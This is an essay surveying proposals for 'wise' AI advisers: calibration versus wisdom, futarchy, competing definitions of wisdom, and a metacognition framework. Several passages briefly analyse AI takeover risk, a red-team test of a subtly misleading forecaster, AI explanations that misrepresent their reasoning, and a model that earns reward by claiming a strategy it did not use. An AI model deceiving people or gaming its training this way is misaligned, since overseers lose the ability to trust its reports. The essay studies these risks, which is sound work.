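A defender of truthfulness can accept the tunnel story and blame the official for asking too little. The standard method in decision theory is to list the options, estimate how likely each result is under each option, decide how good or bad each result would be, and pick the option with the highest expected value. A calibrated forecaster supplies the probabilities and the user supplies the values. If the official had asked about the chance and size of a loss as well as the date, the answers would have been enough to reject the tunnel without any appeal to wisdom.

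Tetlock and colleagues describe this division of labour for warnings about danger. Forecasters estimate how likely a threat is, and policymakers decide how high the estimate must be before they raise an alarm. A low threshold catches more real threats but produces more false alarms. The paper's hypothetical figures, loosely based on tournament results, illustrate the benefit of greater accuracy.

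| Share of real threats that trigger an alarm | Share of harmless cases that also do, with superforecasters | The same, with regular forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

Better forecasts reduce false alarms at any given level of caution, and policymakers still choose how cautious to be. Refusing to estimate the probability of a catastrophe doesn't avoid the problem, because, as Tetlock and colleagues argue, any judgement about which dangers deserve attention contains an implicit probability estimate. They add that without a way to dismiss unlikely stories, anyone with a frightening one could veto any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. A wise AI adviser that warns an official against a large-scale error is likewise making a forecast, even if it gives no number.

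This is a good reply to the claim that some questions never resolve, because it shows that people need probabilities even where they can't check them. It is a weaker reply to the other premises. The recipe begins with a list of options, and the official had only two, building or not building. Suppose a survey costing 1 million euros would show for certain whether the ground is stable.

| Option | Possible results, in millions of euros | Expected value |
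|---|---|---|
| Build now | 95%: +10; 5%: −1,000 | −40.5 |
| Don't build | 0 | 0 |
| Survey first, and build only if the ground is stable | 95%: +9; 5%: −1 | +8.5 |

The best of the three options, the survey, was missing at first. A perfectly calibrated forecaster could have compared all three, but only after someone had thought of the survey.

The defender might answer that the official should ask for questions and options too. Evans and colleagues suggested something similar when they proposed that users ask a system whether further research would change their minds. In the tunnel example, "Is there anything else I would want to know before deciding?" would probably have been enough, which counts in favour of the older target. But asking this works only when the system already has the relevant fact and can tell that it matters. If the system has never considered the state of the ground,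 it can truthfully answer "Not that I know of", because truthfulness sets no standard for how hard it should have looked. Truthfulness and calibration are therefore necessary for good advice but not sufficient. Good advice also requires a search for questions and options and a choice of values, and the word "wisdom" covers both without separating them.

In *Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'*, Delaney complained that the competition's definition of wisdom came close to good thinking, since avoiding large errors is part of reasoning well. He wanted AI systems to reason superbly and report their reasoning truthfully, while people kept making the overall moral judgements. His example was a system that works out the consequences of common moral intuitions, as the philosopher Peter Singer does, and shows each step so that other people can check it.

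### Asking what happens if we act

The reply also depends on conditional questions, such as "If we build the tunnel, how likely is a large loss?" In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight (2025) argues that such questions invite the wrong kind of answer. The essay criticises futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to choose policies with prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Traders bet on what will happen if each option is chosen. The government picks the option with the best forecast, and the organisers cancel the bets on options that are not carried out.

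The probability of a result *given* an action can differ from its probability *because of* the action. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they also tend to be thinner and richer and to smoke less, so we can't infer much from the figure about what the vitamin does. Similarly, if officials mostly approve city tunnels after engineers have reported good ground, a system that learns from finished tunnels will predict that approved tunnels rarely damage buildings. That prediction is correct and well calibrated, but it doesn't help an official who hasn't checked the ground.

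Letting the market make the decision doesn't solve this. Dynomight imagines two coins, of which the organisers will flip the one whose contracts cost more. A trader is sure that coin A lands heads 60% of the time. She thinks coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Coin A is the better choice, but she will pay more for coin B's contracts. If other traders learn that coin B always lands tails, its price will drop, it won't be flipped, and she will get her money back. If they learn that it always lands heads, she will win.

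Hanson (2025), in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, considers the problem fixable. He suggests letting people with inside information trade, announcing the timing of decisions clearly, or using prices that depend on random decisions. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he suggests that a government randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise accept, so that forecasts of what happens without a change are not distorted by the government's reasons for refusing it. He admits that forecasts for changes that go ahead may still be distorted. The method suits governments that make many small, reversible decisions. It would be hard to justify for one-off decisions, such as whether to go to war, where people most want good advice. Dynomight also thinks conditional markets are worth having, as one piece of evidence among others.

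### Finnveden's case for understanding

In his Forethought essay, Finnveden asks which abilities AI will acquire by default, rather than how good answers can mislead. The answer depends on feedback, which is usually better for "building" than for "understanding". He points out that it is easier to measure whether someone has developed a powerful technology than whether they correctly predicted that releasing it would cause an irreversible catastrophe. Because training follows what people can measure, developers can expect steady progress in building but will need special effort to make the same progress in understanding.

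He sketches how that effort might go for forecasts at three distances:

- For events a few days away, automatically written questions produce enough data for a system to learn rules of thumb that nobody can put into words.
- For events between one month and a year away, there is too little data for that, but researchers can tell systems to use different styles of reasoning and see which ones do better.
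- For events more than a year away there is no ground truth to train on. People have to judge the reasoning themselves, guided by what worked at shorter distances.

Because the last step relies on human judgement, Finnveden wants the lessons from shorter forecasts in a form people can understand, such as "arguments from analogy tend to work poorly", rather than a 100,000-word prompt that works for unknown reasons. He also proposes a test in which one team tries to make a forecasting system subtly misleading. If people who consult it believe terrible forecasts on questions they can check, they should assume that a deceptive system could also fool them about the distant future.

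The essay gives another example of how an accurate number can be insufficient even when it answers the right question. An AI system trained to predict the stock market might have powerful methods and interesting hypotheses about the world, but its developer would see only its projected prices. The official in the tunnel example would have the same problem if given only "90%". Without the reasons behind it, a number rarely suggests new questions.

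Finnveden was still motivated by the danger that people will underestimate the risk of an AI takeover. He now called such mistakes "unforced errors", a tennis term for mistakes the opponent did nothing to cause, and thought they also account for most of the risk of human extinction. He said his own estimate of takeover risk would more than halve if he expected people to have "reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about AI takeover risk".

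Finnveden's remark favours the older target, truthful and calibrated AI, more than anything else in the discussion. He estimates that good calibration would remove more than half of the risk of AI takeover, so no further improvement, in wisdom or anything else, could remove as much. But takeover is an unusual case because the three things that a calibrated forecaster can't supply are already there: people are asking the question, the main option (to slow down or stop) is on the table, and nearly all agree that the outcome would be terrible. The remark tells us little about cases where people disagree about values or haven't yet noticed the question. Even for takeover, Finnveden allows that calibrated beliefs might not stop a race in which each side cares about beating its rival roughly as much as it cares about avoiding a takeover, although he is fairly optimistic that countries would find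 a way out if all of them put the risk at 20% or more.

The remark also concerns what people believe, and an AI system's accurate answer won't change that if nobody trusts it. Finnveden notes that forecasting with explicit probabilities never became widely popular among people, though he expects AI forecasting to spread more easily because AI developers already measure performance in numbers. As with any rare catastrophe, nobody can show that a 20% chance of takeover is well calibrated. Even if truthfulness and calibration are the right goal for this question, they may be very hard to train or verify. The "more than halve" figure is one person's estimate, given without a calculation.

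### Later statements on both sides

The two targets have since become harder to tell apart. In a later newsletter, Forethought mentions both together, still hoping that AI can keep decision-makers from making catastrophic unforced errors "through lack of information or understanding". A reader commented on the Forethought newsletter that good results are roughly the product of how much people try to understand clearly and how able they are to do so. On that view, better answers achieve little among people who don't want them.

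The same blurring appears in Goldhaber's *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, which calls its advisors "wise" but requires them to use reliable methods consistently to find out what is true, avoid deceiving themselves, and share enough common ground to trust one another's reasoning. Goldhaber predicts that such advisors would warn people against letting AI systems rapidly design ever more capable successors, if that is in fact dangerous, and that governments and the public could then coordinate around the warning. He would not build this warning in, because people would have no reason to trust an advisor whose makers had written its conclusion beforehand. Like Finnveden, he needs no separate ingredient called wisdom because he assumes that almost everyone stands to lose from the same outcome. He acknowledges that nobody may be able to confirm that the advice is wise and accurate.

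Psychologists have argued the opposite, that AI lacks something that more intelligence will not provide. In the University of Waterloo's *How to make wise AI systems*, Sam Johnson, who co-led a study on the subject, says that AI is getting smarter every day but lacks wisdom, by which he means the mental skills for difficult decisions and unpredictable social situations. Such skills would help with the search for questions and options, but might not help with values. A reader of a *Summary* of that study on the forum LessWrong commented that wisdom in this sense helps people or systems fulfil the values they have but does not define what those values should be.

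## What the proposals mean by wisdom

People who want to build wise AI disagree about what "wise" means, and the entrants to the 2024 competition offered definitions that would lead to quite different systems. Three imaginary cases help to tell the definitions apart:

- A general has to capture a port before winter. She lists the possible routes, works out the likely losses on each and picks the route with the fewest. She can show her calculations to anyone.
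- A village elder tells young farmers not to build in the meadow by the river. His advice has been sound for forty years, but when they ask for his reasons, he can't give any.
- A language model answers every dilemma with a proverb. When someone asks whether to take a job abroad, it may reply "look before you leap" or, just as readily, "he who hesitates is lost".

### Avoiding large-scale errors

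The competition's definition of wisdom is based on results, not on how anyone does the thinking, so the elder counts as wise as long as his advice keeps people out of trouble.

Suppose the general's government wants the port so that ships can land grain for a starving city, but the route with the fewest losses depends on shelling the docks. She chooses that route and captures the port on time, but no ship can unload. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, her plan was smart but not wise. She may have calculated the losses correctly, but she compared the routes by the wrong measure.

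The proverb model fails because its replies recommend both boldness and caution. It would do better if its developer deleted all the bold proverbs, since "better safe than sorry" steers many people away from disaster. But the definition doesn't settle whether a missed opportunity is a large-scale error, so it's unclear whether this change would make the model wise. If missed opportunities don't count, an adviser who always recommends doing nothing will look wise, but if they do, evaluators have to estimate the results of actions nobody took.

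A definition based on results also makes it hard to say how wisdom differs from good thinking in general, which was one of Delaney's complaints. Several entrants tried to identify the difference by looking at where wise judgement comes from.

### Laine's definition: judgement distilled from experience

Laine's essays start from a distinction between two ways of solving a problem. In direct optimisation, a system searches for a solution on the spot. It considers the possible actions y, estimates how good each would be for the problem x, and takes the best:

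f(x) = the y with the highest estimated reward R(x, y)

In amortised optimisation, most of the work happened earlier. The system distilled many past examples into a set of parameters φ, and now it only has to apply them:

f(x) = g(x; φ)

A chess program that searches through possible moves optimises directly, while a neural network that has learned from many games and outputs a move at once relies on amortised optimisation. Most real achievements mix the two. A programmer who invents a new algorithm, for example, learned the programming language from somebody else.

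Laine noticed that the distinction between amortised and direct optimisation fits many of the usual contrasts between intelligence and wisdom. We associate intelligence with youth, speed, novelty and answers that are easy to check, and wisdom with age, slowness, lessons from elders and judgements that are hard to verify. One of his examples is arrow-making among the Fuegians, an indigenous people of South America, which takes 14 steps, 7 tools and 6 materials. No single person could have invented it. He concluded that much of wisdom consists of mental qualities that come more from amortised than from direct optimisation.

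The elder fits this definition best. The general seems closer to intelligence because she searches through her options and compares them, though Laine argues that nobody can plan on a large scale by searching alone. A campaign with eight stages and ten options at each stage has 100 million possible plans. If the general knows from experience that only two options per stage deserve attention, she has 256 to consider. She might also reason about fronts and allies instead of individual units, but she needs history, or a very good model of the details, to know how fronts and allies behave. Laine also counts it as wisdom that the Kennedy administration learned from the failed Bay of Pigs invasion and handled the Cuban Missile Crisis better. Part of what it learned was to improve its methods of analysis, so careful procedure can itself be a product of experience.

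The proverb model is an awkward case for the idea that wisdom comes from amortised optimisation, because language models are products of amortised optimisation and proverbs are lessons that many people have handed down. Manley, one of the judges, asked why GPT-1, an early and weak language model, isn't wise if amortised optimisation is what matters. The narrower claim in the published essays avoids this problem. It is that a wise person is good at using the products of past optimisation, such as tools, traditions and maxims, to make new ones. The proverb model doesn't meet this definition because it has maxims but doesn't use them to make anything.

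### How much experience is worth when the world speeds up

Laine's definition implies that wisdom could lose some of its value, because accumulated experience helps most when the future resembles the past. Before the industrial revolution, people did well to copy their grandparents, but today parents ask their children for help with technology. If AI makes the world change even faster, fresh thinking should become more valuable relative to experience.

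He tested this idea with a simple model. The stock of useful past results is the sum of all earlier thinking, with each year's thinking weighted by the share that is still relevant. In one version, the amount of new thinking grows at a steady rate g, and old results lose relevance at a steady rate λ. The sum then works out to

stock = this year's thinking / (g + λ)

With illustrative rates of 3% for growth and 2% for lost relevance, the stock is worth 20 years of thinking at the current pace. If AI raised growth to 30%, the stock would be worth only about three years, and it would stay at that level while growth stayed at 30%. Experience would lose much of its relative value but not all of it, which is why Laine expects AI to reduce the importance of amortised optimisation but not eliminate it.

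The model may overstate the value of experience, because it assumes that lessons lose relevance at a fixed rate. Faster change presumably makes old lessons go out of date sooner. If that rate rose to 20%, the stock would be worth two years instead of three. Laine also warns that the model is less useful for the period just after a very sudden jump in AI abilities, a period that worries many people in AI safety.

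The model treats the whole world as one thinker. An individual or a small country does only a tiny part of the world's thinking but can copy much of what others have found out. Past results are therefore worth far more to it, relative to its own thinking, than to the world as a whole.

For problems without useful precedents, including how to handle advanced AI, Laine suggests that AI systems could make it easy to simulate many scenarios, as armies do in war games. He is less hopeful about mistaken categories. AI Impacts, listing points from Laine's summary, includes "wrong paradigms" as a kind of strategic error that seems hard to solve with AI. Laine also worried that AI might make bad theories last longer. Astronomers who did the arithmetic by hand had a reason to tire of a clumsy theory, but a machine that patches the theory in the background removes that reason.

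Saad was persuaded that the contrast between direct and amortised optimisation explains a lot about the difference between intelligence and wisdom. Nguyen praised Laine for anticipating objections, but she found the ideas poorly connected and thought such abstract work would take a long time to have any practical effect. Both were assessing Laine's original submission, which he later split into three parts.

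### When it is wise to follow a tradition

Manley made a more basic criticism of Laine, arguing that following inherited practice is wise only when people know why they should rely on it. In his best case, an arrow-maker knows that many generations have improved the method and that she is unlikely to design a better one from scratch. In his worst case, someone copies their ancestors' customs out of superstition, and a harmful custom survives longer than it should. Both use the results of amortised optimisation, so Manley thought the difference was clear and deliberate reasoning about when to trust the past, which Laine had classed as intelligence rather than wisdom.

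Manley added that a practice can survive without being good for anyone, because some ideas last only because they spread easily. Laine himself retells a story that the mathematician Paul Erdős used to touch walls as he walked, and that other mathematicians copied him in case it was the secret of his success.

The original submission made a stronger claim about wisdom and amortised optimisation than the published essays do, and Laine now agrees that using amortised optimisation doesn't by itself make a decision wise. He still disagrees with Manley about how much people need to understand. One of his examples is manioc, a South American root that slowly poisons people who don't prepare it in a particular way. A sceptic might find that boiling it seems to work just as well, teach this to her friends, and fall ill twenty years later without ever discovering the cause. Cooks who keep to the long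 method avoid this, though the only reason they can give is that people have always done it this way.

Laine defends them. If the most successful people around you follow traditions closely, and you know of nobody who broke with one and prospered, the evidence favours following the tradition. He thinks we set the bar very high if we require people to understand the philosophy behind this inference before we call them wise.

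Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate knowing how a method works from having a good reason to rely on it. The cooks don't know how the long method works, but they have a good reason to rely on it, and Manley asks only for the reason. Similarly, the young farmers in the village can't check the elder's thinking, but they can see his record and ask whether it still applies. If engineers have built a dam upstream, the river no longer behaves as it did during his forty years of experience. By Manley's standard, the farmers who ask about the dam are wiser than those who simply obey.

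### Ruthenis's definition: predicting where a way of thinking leads

Ruthenis, in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, builds the question of when to trust one's methods into the definition itself. He starts with object-level heuristics, the ordinary rules of thumb that people use to make plans and draw conclusions. In the world, a cause X produces an effect Y, which he writes as X → Y. A planner reasons backwards from the effect she wants to an action that would cause it, so her heuristic is Y → X. Wisdom takes that heuristic as its input and predicts what will really happen to someone who uses it:

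(Y → X) → Y

Suppose you are reading in bed at 1:00 and have to get up early. You reason that one more chapter takes 15 minutes and that going to sleep 15 minutes later makes hardly any difference. This is correct every time, but after more than twenty chapters it is 6:40. A wise reader remembers the last time this happened and turns off the light despite this reasoning.

Ruthenis finds the same pattern in a variety of situations:

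- **Side effects.** A surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. But if doctors did this regularly, people would stop going to hospital, and more of them would suffer in the end.
- **One's own record.** Someone who once mistook a thoughtless remark for hatred doubts the same conclusion when it next comes to mind.
- **Reputation.** People who always give in to blackmail attract blackmailers.
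- **Common sense.** An investor starts from a share's market price and adjusts it for anything she knows that others don't, because working out the value from scratch usually goes worse.
- **The outside view.** A physicist who feels certain of a revolutionary theory considers how often such theories turn out to contain an error.

In each case, people reach a conclusion, ask what usually happens when someone reasons this way, and correct the conclusion if necessary. By this standard, the general should also check how long past campaigns took compared with their plans. Suppose she plans a ten-week campaign and winter is twelve weeks away. If her staff's past campaigns took 50% longer than planned, she should expect this one to take fifteen weeks and run three weeks into winter.

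That step wouldn't necessarily save the docks, because the general would have to ask what happens when commanders compare routes only by their losses, and the formula gives her no reason to choose that question over the one about delays. Ruthenis accepts that going "meta" can be overdone. People misuse the outside view too, so an even wiser person knows when to trust her detailed reasoning. But that judgement could also be mistaken, and the definition includes no rule for when to stop. It also doesn't require the prediction to be right. For example, a gambler who believes that his hunches always pay off is also predicting something about his own way of thinking. So Ruthenis explains what wise thinking is about, but measuring it still requires a separate test of whether the thinking is any good.

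The elder counts as wise through what Ruthenis calls "crystallized wisdom". Lessons about ways of thinking often take a lot of experience to learn, so people tend to store them as habits, hunches and cultural norms, sometimes without reference to the original mistake. Ruthenis thinks that anyone with enough time and computing power could work out such lessons explicitly from a good model of the subject, with no practical experience. If so, there would be a reason for the elder's advice even if nobody in the village could state it.

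His treatment of blackmail fits this awkwardly. He compares calm, reasonable Alice, who would pay a blackmailer, with Carol, who becomes so violent when provoked that no sensible criminal would threaten her. Carol is better off, but he would call her wise only if she had chosen this temperament after working out that it would protect her. Yet he doesn't require the elder to have reasons for his hunches, perhaps because they come from long experience of what goes well, while Carol's temper protects her by accident. The farmers would need to know the elder's history to tell whether his hunches came from such experience.

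A proverb such as "haste makes waste" is a small piece of crystallised wisdom, since it predicts the result of acting in a certain way. The proverb model still fails because it can't detect whether the person it is responding to is being too hasty or too slow.

The judges liked the essay's ambition more than its argument. Manley thought Ruthenis had described only one characteristic thing that wise people do, but that his account made a finer distinction than Laine's. It explains why some products of long experience aren't wise, and why someone can be wise without long experience. Nguyen found that many claims were not argued for, and Saad thought the essay was bold but not cautious enough. Both wanted readers to approach it critically. Ruthenis acknowledges some of the weaknesses, saying that the part of his model dealing with inference, as opposed to planning, "seems off to me".

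Ruthenis also doubts that wisdom will lag behind intelligence. He regards wisdom as an extra trick for making correct plans, so he expects any AI that can plan far ahead in many areas to acquire it. Laine was more worried and compared AI to industrial food, which gave people plenty of calories but sometimes too few nutrients. If Ruthenis is right, there is less need for special work on wise AI, at least for very capable systems. But he doesn't find this reassuring. In his example, an AI told to earn as much money as possible by any means necessary would carry out the order wisely without asking whether a wiser person would have given it.

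### Delaney's objection: wisdom that nobody can check

Delaney defined wisdom more narrowly to argue against it. In the summary that AI Impacts published, he takes wisdom to be more intuitive than carefully reasoned, which distinguishes it from good thinking but means that others have to accept it on faith. That is tolerable with a village elder but would be dangerous with the first AI systems as capable as people, because people must be able to check the reasons for any action those systems propose. Delaney concludes that developers should build careful reasoners and not "wise" AI.

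He admitted that he might be moving the goalposts. He joked that he had met the competition's own definition of wisdom by noticing bad assumptions in an old way of dividing up the subject.

The conclusion depends on the definition. Under the competition's definition, a careful reasoner that avoids large blunders is wise, so the AI Delaney recommends counts as wise AI. Manley, who told readers to treat the essay as a counterweight to Laine's, made this dependence explicit. He wrote that we may want to avoid building wise systems *insofar as* we take wisdom to be mysterious and illegible, meaning that nobody can follow the steps of the reasoning.

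Leong wants developers to build wise advisers but doesn't commit to a precise definition of wisdom. In *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, he describes his idea as much the same as an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly makes itself more capable, but with wisdom instead. He concedes that this is rather vague and thinks that early work can proceed without a more exact definition. Delaney's conclusion doesn't apply to his proposal, since he hasn't defined wisdom as intuition. But his definition is so loose that nobody can yet say whether his advisers would be able to explain themselves. They may not be able to if they learn to imitate people who are wise but inarticulate.

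Whatever we call it, developers still have a choice between building a system that gives good answers without reasons and one whose reasoning people can inspect, and Delaney is right that these need different treatment. The elder's record is some evidence, but it is weaker than it looks. An adviser who is wrong 5% of the time would have nearly a 5% chance of giving sixty pieces of advice without a mistake, so even a perfect record of that length can't rule out an error rate that would be unacceptable for decisions about war or dangerous technology. The record is also weak evidence about new situations. Here Laine's argument supports Delaney's, because hunches from the past become less reliable when the world changes quickly, and a good record then gives people less reason to trust them.

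But demanding reasons has drawbacks too. A careful reasoner who rejected every practice that nobody could explain would have boiled the manioc. Nguyen thought a fuller essay would have asked what the organisers found appealing about wisdom, and whether some part of it was worth having despite the danger. One answer is that a careful reasoner can rely on tradition openly. An AI system could report that the long method is very old, that its users stay healthy and that slow poisoning would be hard to detect. It could then recommend keeping the method until somebody has tested a shorter one. People could check each of those statements, although neither they nor the system would know how the method works.

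Legible reasoning doesn't reveal everything, either. The general can show all her calculations, but they won't include the routes she never thought of. A system's explanation may also not match how it reached its answer. Ashwin Acharya and Michaelah Gertz-Billingsley, whose essay on government advice won one of the smaller prizes, listed "misrepresentation of their own thought processes" among the problems that make AI systems poor advisers. Delaney's recommendation therefore works only if the reasons people check are the ones that produced the advice.

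### Where the definitions conflict

The three cases come out differently under the four definitions:

| Definition of wisdom | The general | The elder | The proverb model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding large-scale errors (Cotton-Barratt) | Wise if her plans keep to their purpose | Wise while his advice works | Not wise, unless caution alone is enough |
| Skilled use of what past optimisation produced (Laine) | Wise if experience guides her search | Wise | Not wise, though it stores what others learned |
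| Predicting where a way of thinking leads (Ruthenis) | Wise if she asks how such plans usually turn out | Wise, if his hunches come from experience | Not wise |
| Intuitive good judgement (Delaney) | Rational, but not wise | Wise | Not wise, but hard to tell from the elder |

The elder can count as wise under all four definitions, which may be why people can discuss wise AI for a long time without noticing that they disagree. The general is a better test, because she is not wise under Delaney's definition, since she reasons step by step, but can count as wise under each of the other three if certain conditions are met.

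Laine's definition is close to Delaney's, since Laine lists "illegible" among the features of wisdom, but they differ because past experience can come with a full explanation. Suppose a historian studies every siege of a port over a two-century period and publishes her data. She can be wise in Laine's sense, because she is drawing on the results of past optimisation, but she isn't wise in Delaney's, because anyone can check her work.

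Ruthenis and Laine both value the lessons of experience, but they disagree about a powerful AI without any. Ruthenis thinks it could work out wise heuristics by itself, whereas Laine would call this a triumph of direct optimisation. Both also disagree with Cotton-Barratt, who wants wisdom to include noticing that one's categories are mistaken. Laine says his picture mostly leaves out choosing the right questions and categories, and Ruthenis assigns the search for new categories to philosophy.

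The entrants also disagree about whether wisdom requires good goals. Laine notes that a wise person, like an intelligent one, need not be morally good. But one of the two definitions in *Designing Artificial Wisdom* includes good final goals, and by that definition the general can't be wise in an unjust war, however well she plans it.

The remaining differences are mostly a matter of emphasis. The competition's definition describes a result, and both experience and scrutiny of one's own thinking are ways to reach it. A general who drew on history to choose her routes, asked how similar plans had turned out and remembered what the port was for would satisfy Cotton-Barratt, Laine and Ruthenis. The psychological account in *Imagining and building wise machines* also combines practical rules of thumb with strategies for deciding when to use them. Delaney's definition can't be combined with the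 others, because by his standard the general becomes less wise each time she explains herself better.

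## Wisdom as oversight of one's own reasoning

*Imagining and building wise machines* treats checking one's own reasoning as central to wisdom, as when a general asks how similar campaigns turned out. Eleven researchers wrote it, including the psychologists Samuel Johnson and Igor Grossmann, the behavioural scientist Nick Chater, and the computer scientists Amir-Hossein Karimi and Yoshua Bengio. They posted a first version in November 2024, revised it in December 2025, and published it in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. It is an opinion article that proposes a theory and reviews other people's experiments without adding new ones.

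"Imagining and Building Wise Machines" argues that AI is weak at metacognition, which means monitoring and steering one's own reasoning. One of its examples of human wisdom is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because he knows more about a patient's history than she does.

### Problems that calculation can't solve

Johnson and colleagues describe wisdom as a set of abilities for solving intractable problems, which people can't solve with analytic techniques such as calculating the best option. They list seven things that can make a problem intractable. The hospital cases in this table are hypothetical.

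| Source of difficulty | A case from a hospital |
|---|---|
| Incommensurable values, which share no common scale | A patient must choose between living longer and staying well enough to paint |
| Transformative outcomes, which change what a person wants | After a transplant, a patient no longer cares about the career she hoped to save |
| Radical uncertainty, when nobody can list the possible outcomes | A doctor treats the first known case of a new disease |
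| Chaos, when tiny differences at the start lead to very different results | An irregular heartbeat takes another course after a slight change in timing |
| A changing process | Bacteria become resistant, so last year's success rates no longer apply |
| An unfamiliar situation | A patient's history is unlike anything the doctor has seen |
| Infeasible computation | A manager looks for the best order for 30 operations, out of more than 10³² |

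These difficulties affect different parts of the standard method in decision theory. Incommensurable values and transformative outcomes make it hard to say how good each result would be. Infeasible computation makes it impossible to compare all the options. The other four make it hard, though not always impossible, to assign probabilities. The weather is chaotic, for example, but forecasters can still give well-calibrated chances of rain for the next day.

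### Daphne's strategies and how she controls them

Daphne's patient is an unfamiliar case. Suppose he is short of breath, and her colleague remembers that he had radiotherapy to the chest as a teenager, which can damage the heart decades later. She has several ways of reaching a diagnosis, which Johnson and colleagues call object-level strategies because they deal with the problem itself:

- Heuristics, such as "trust your judgement", use little information. They sometimes beat a full analysis because they ignore accidental details of past cases that won't recur.
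- In narrative thinking, someone builds a causal story that explains the situation and predicts what comes next. Daphne's story might be that a heart valve is failing.
- Decision technologies are formal procedures, such as a score that calculates a patient's risk from his age and blood pressure.

These strategies can conflict, and each can fail. The imaginary proverb model in the previous section had many heuristics but no way to choose between them. Johnson and colleagues think that wise people manage their strategies through three control processes.

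Daphne first seeks inputs. She recognises that she doesn't understand the symptoms, which takes intellectual humility, and asks the colleague who has treated the patient before.

She then has to resolve a conflict between "trust your judgement" and "trust knowledgeable experts". She considers whether the patient's unusual history makes her colleague's knowledge more relevant or less, and decides to adopt his view.

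Finally, she monitors the outcome. If radiotherapy is to blame, a scan should show a certain kind of damage. If the scan looks normal, she should reconsider, however much she respects her colleague.

The skills Daphne uses belong to what the authors call perspectival metacognition, the part of metacognition that weighs several viewpoints, the limits of one's knowledge and the context when no single answer is correct. It also includes imagining different ways a situation could develop and balancing different people's interests. Metacognition also covers simpler checks, such as rechecking a sum, where it is clear what counts as an error.

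In *Coding wisdom*, Warwick Business School's press release about the article, Grossmann says wisdom had seemed too philosophical to formalise for machines, but breaking it down into strategies gives researchers "a concrete roadmap". The list is more specific than the competition's definition of wisdom. But it doesn't settle when each skill is appropriate, so someone still has to judge whether Daphne was right to defer.

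### Four claimed benefits

Johnson and colleagues expect better metacognition to make AI more robust, easier to explain, more cooperative and safer.

A robust system works well in new environments. Current AI systems may give very different answers to similar questions, make systematic errors, or do badly in unfamiliar situations. A system that monitored its own strategies could notice that it had treated two similar cases differently without good reason. It could also look for gaps in its training data, correct for them, and lower its confidence in new situations. But context sometimes justifies different treatment. Two breathless patients may look alike until someone mentions that one has had radiotherapy, so the system has to know which differences matter before it can tell whether it is being inconsistent.

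Explanations depend on metacognition because people need some account of their own reasoning to justify a decision to anyone else. If Daphne knows that she deferred because of the patient's history, she can tell the patient why. An AI system could do the same only if it can observe its own reasoning.

To cooperate, parties have to understand each other, judge which messages to believe and make promises that others can trust. They already have strategies for this, such as believing people with a good record and doubting people with a conflict of interest. These strategies clash when the same person has both, and metacognition helps to decide which matters more. Johnson and colleagues warn that AI could overestimate people's abilities or assume common ground that doesn't exist. For instance, people keep promises partly to avoid shame and guilt, which an AI system may not feel.

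For everyday safety, well-calibrated confidence would help a system direct its checks to the most likely failures, and knowing its own abilities well would let it anticipate them. The proposal also addresses larger dangers, since people can't specify every goal completely and a powerful system might pursue a badly specified one with terrible results. Proponents hope that a wise system would fill in the unstated assumptions as a sensible person would, and they would rather give AI good strategies than a fixed set of values.

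These claims rest mostly on analogy with people. One piece of evidence is that people with wise metacognition care more about the common good, but those people grew up among others whose goodwill they needed. An AI system could learn to consider every viewpoint without caring about any of them.

### Rewarding the strategy along with the answer

Johnson and colleagues suspect that people mostly learn heuristics through experience, whereas the capacity for metacognition largely evolved. If so, more experience alone probably won't give AI good metacognition. They also point out that training usually rewards a model's output, not the reasoning behind it, so a model can learn to copy a wise person's decisions without learning how to make them.

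Developers could first train a model to recognise when a strategy is appropriate, such as when to be humble, and then train it to carry the strategy out. Alternatively, they could ask the model for both a strategy and an answer, and reward it only when both are correct.

A hypothetical example shows what rewarding the pair would change. A medical model assesses 100 patients. For 80 of them it should rely on its own judgement, which is correct for 72. The other 20 have unusual histories, and the right strategy is to ask a colleague, who would be correct for 14. If the model guesses instead of asking, it is correct for 8.

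| What the model does with the 20 unusual patients | Points for correct answers | Points for correct pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on its own judgement | 80 | 72 |
| Asks the colleague | 86 | 86 |
| Claims to have asked, but guesses | 80 | 80 |

Rewarding correct pairs raises the benefit of asking from 6 points to 14, because lucky guesses no longer count. But the bottom row shows that the model can earn 8 extra points by naming the right strategy without using it. Developers can prevent this when the strategy is to consult a colleague, because the message leaves a record. It is much harder to prevent for a strategy such as "consider both sides", which may leave no trace except the model's own account.

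Someone also has to decide which strategy was correct. Johnson and colleagues suggest comparing the model's choice with what a wise person would do, or judging whether its explanations are acceptable. Both options bring human judgement back into the training signal, and judging explanations also rewards models for sounding wise.

### Building oversight into the system

Training may not be enough to give current models oversight of their own reasoning. Johnson and colleagues compare these models to a squirrel, which won't learn to talk however much language it hears. A language model produces one word or part of a word at a time, based on the text so far, and its later layers send nothing back to its earlier ones. Johnson and colleagues accept that such models can do some planning, such as choosing a rhyme in advance. They also count it as a form of metacognition when a model writes out its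 reasoning and then reads it as input, so the objection is weaker for models that write at length before they answer.

The article lists six speculative changes to the design of AI systems:

- The system pauses when its confidence falls below a set threshold, then tries again or seeks outside verification.
- It labels its sources with reliability scores and updates the scores as it learns how accurate they are.
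- A controller chooses among strategies, and a separate auditor checks the results for consistency.
- The system describes its reasoning as it goes, so that people can inspect it.
- Several systems cross-examine one another before they settle on an answer.
- Between tasks, the system replays earlier work and corrects its calibration.

Johnson and colleagues would lower a source's reliability score for information that leads to contradictions as well as for errors, which could penalize useful disagreement. Suppose a system starts each source at 50%, as if it had already seen one accurate report and one inaccurate one. After eight more accurate reports and two inaccurate ones, the score is 9/12, or 75%. Two further marks against the source, whether for errors or contradictions, reduce it to 9/14, or 64%. Daphne's colleague is useful because he contradicts her, and she might not have asked him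 if she had marked him down for every disagreement.

### How much of this is calibration about oneself?

Most tests of metacognition in AI measure how well a system's confidence matches its accuracy. Daphne's case can seem to show that a good match is enough, since the colleague was simply more likely to be right.

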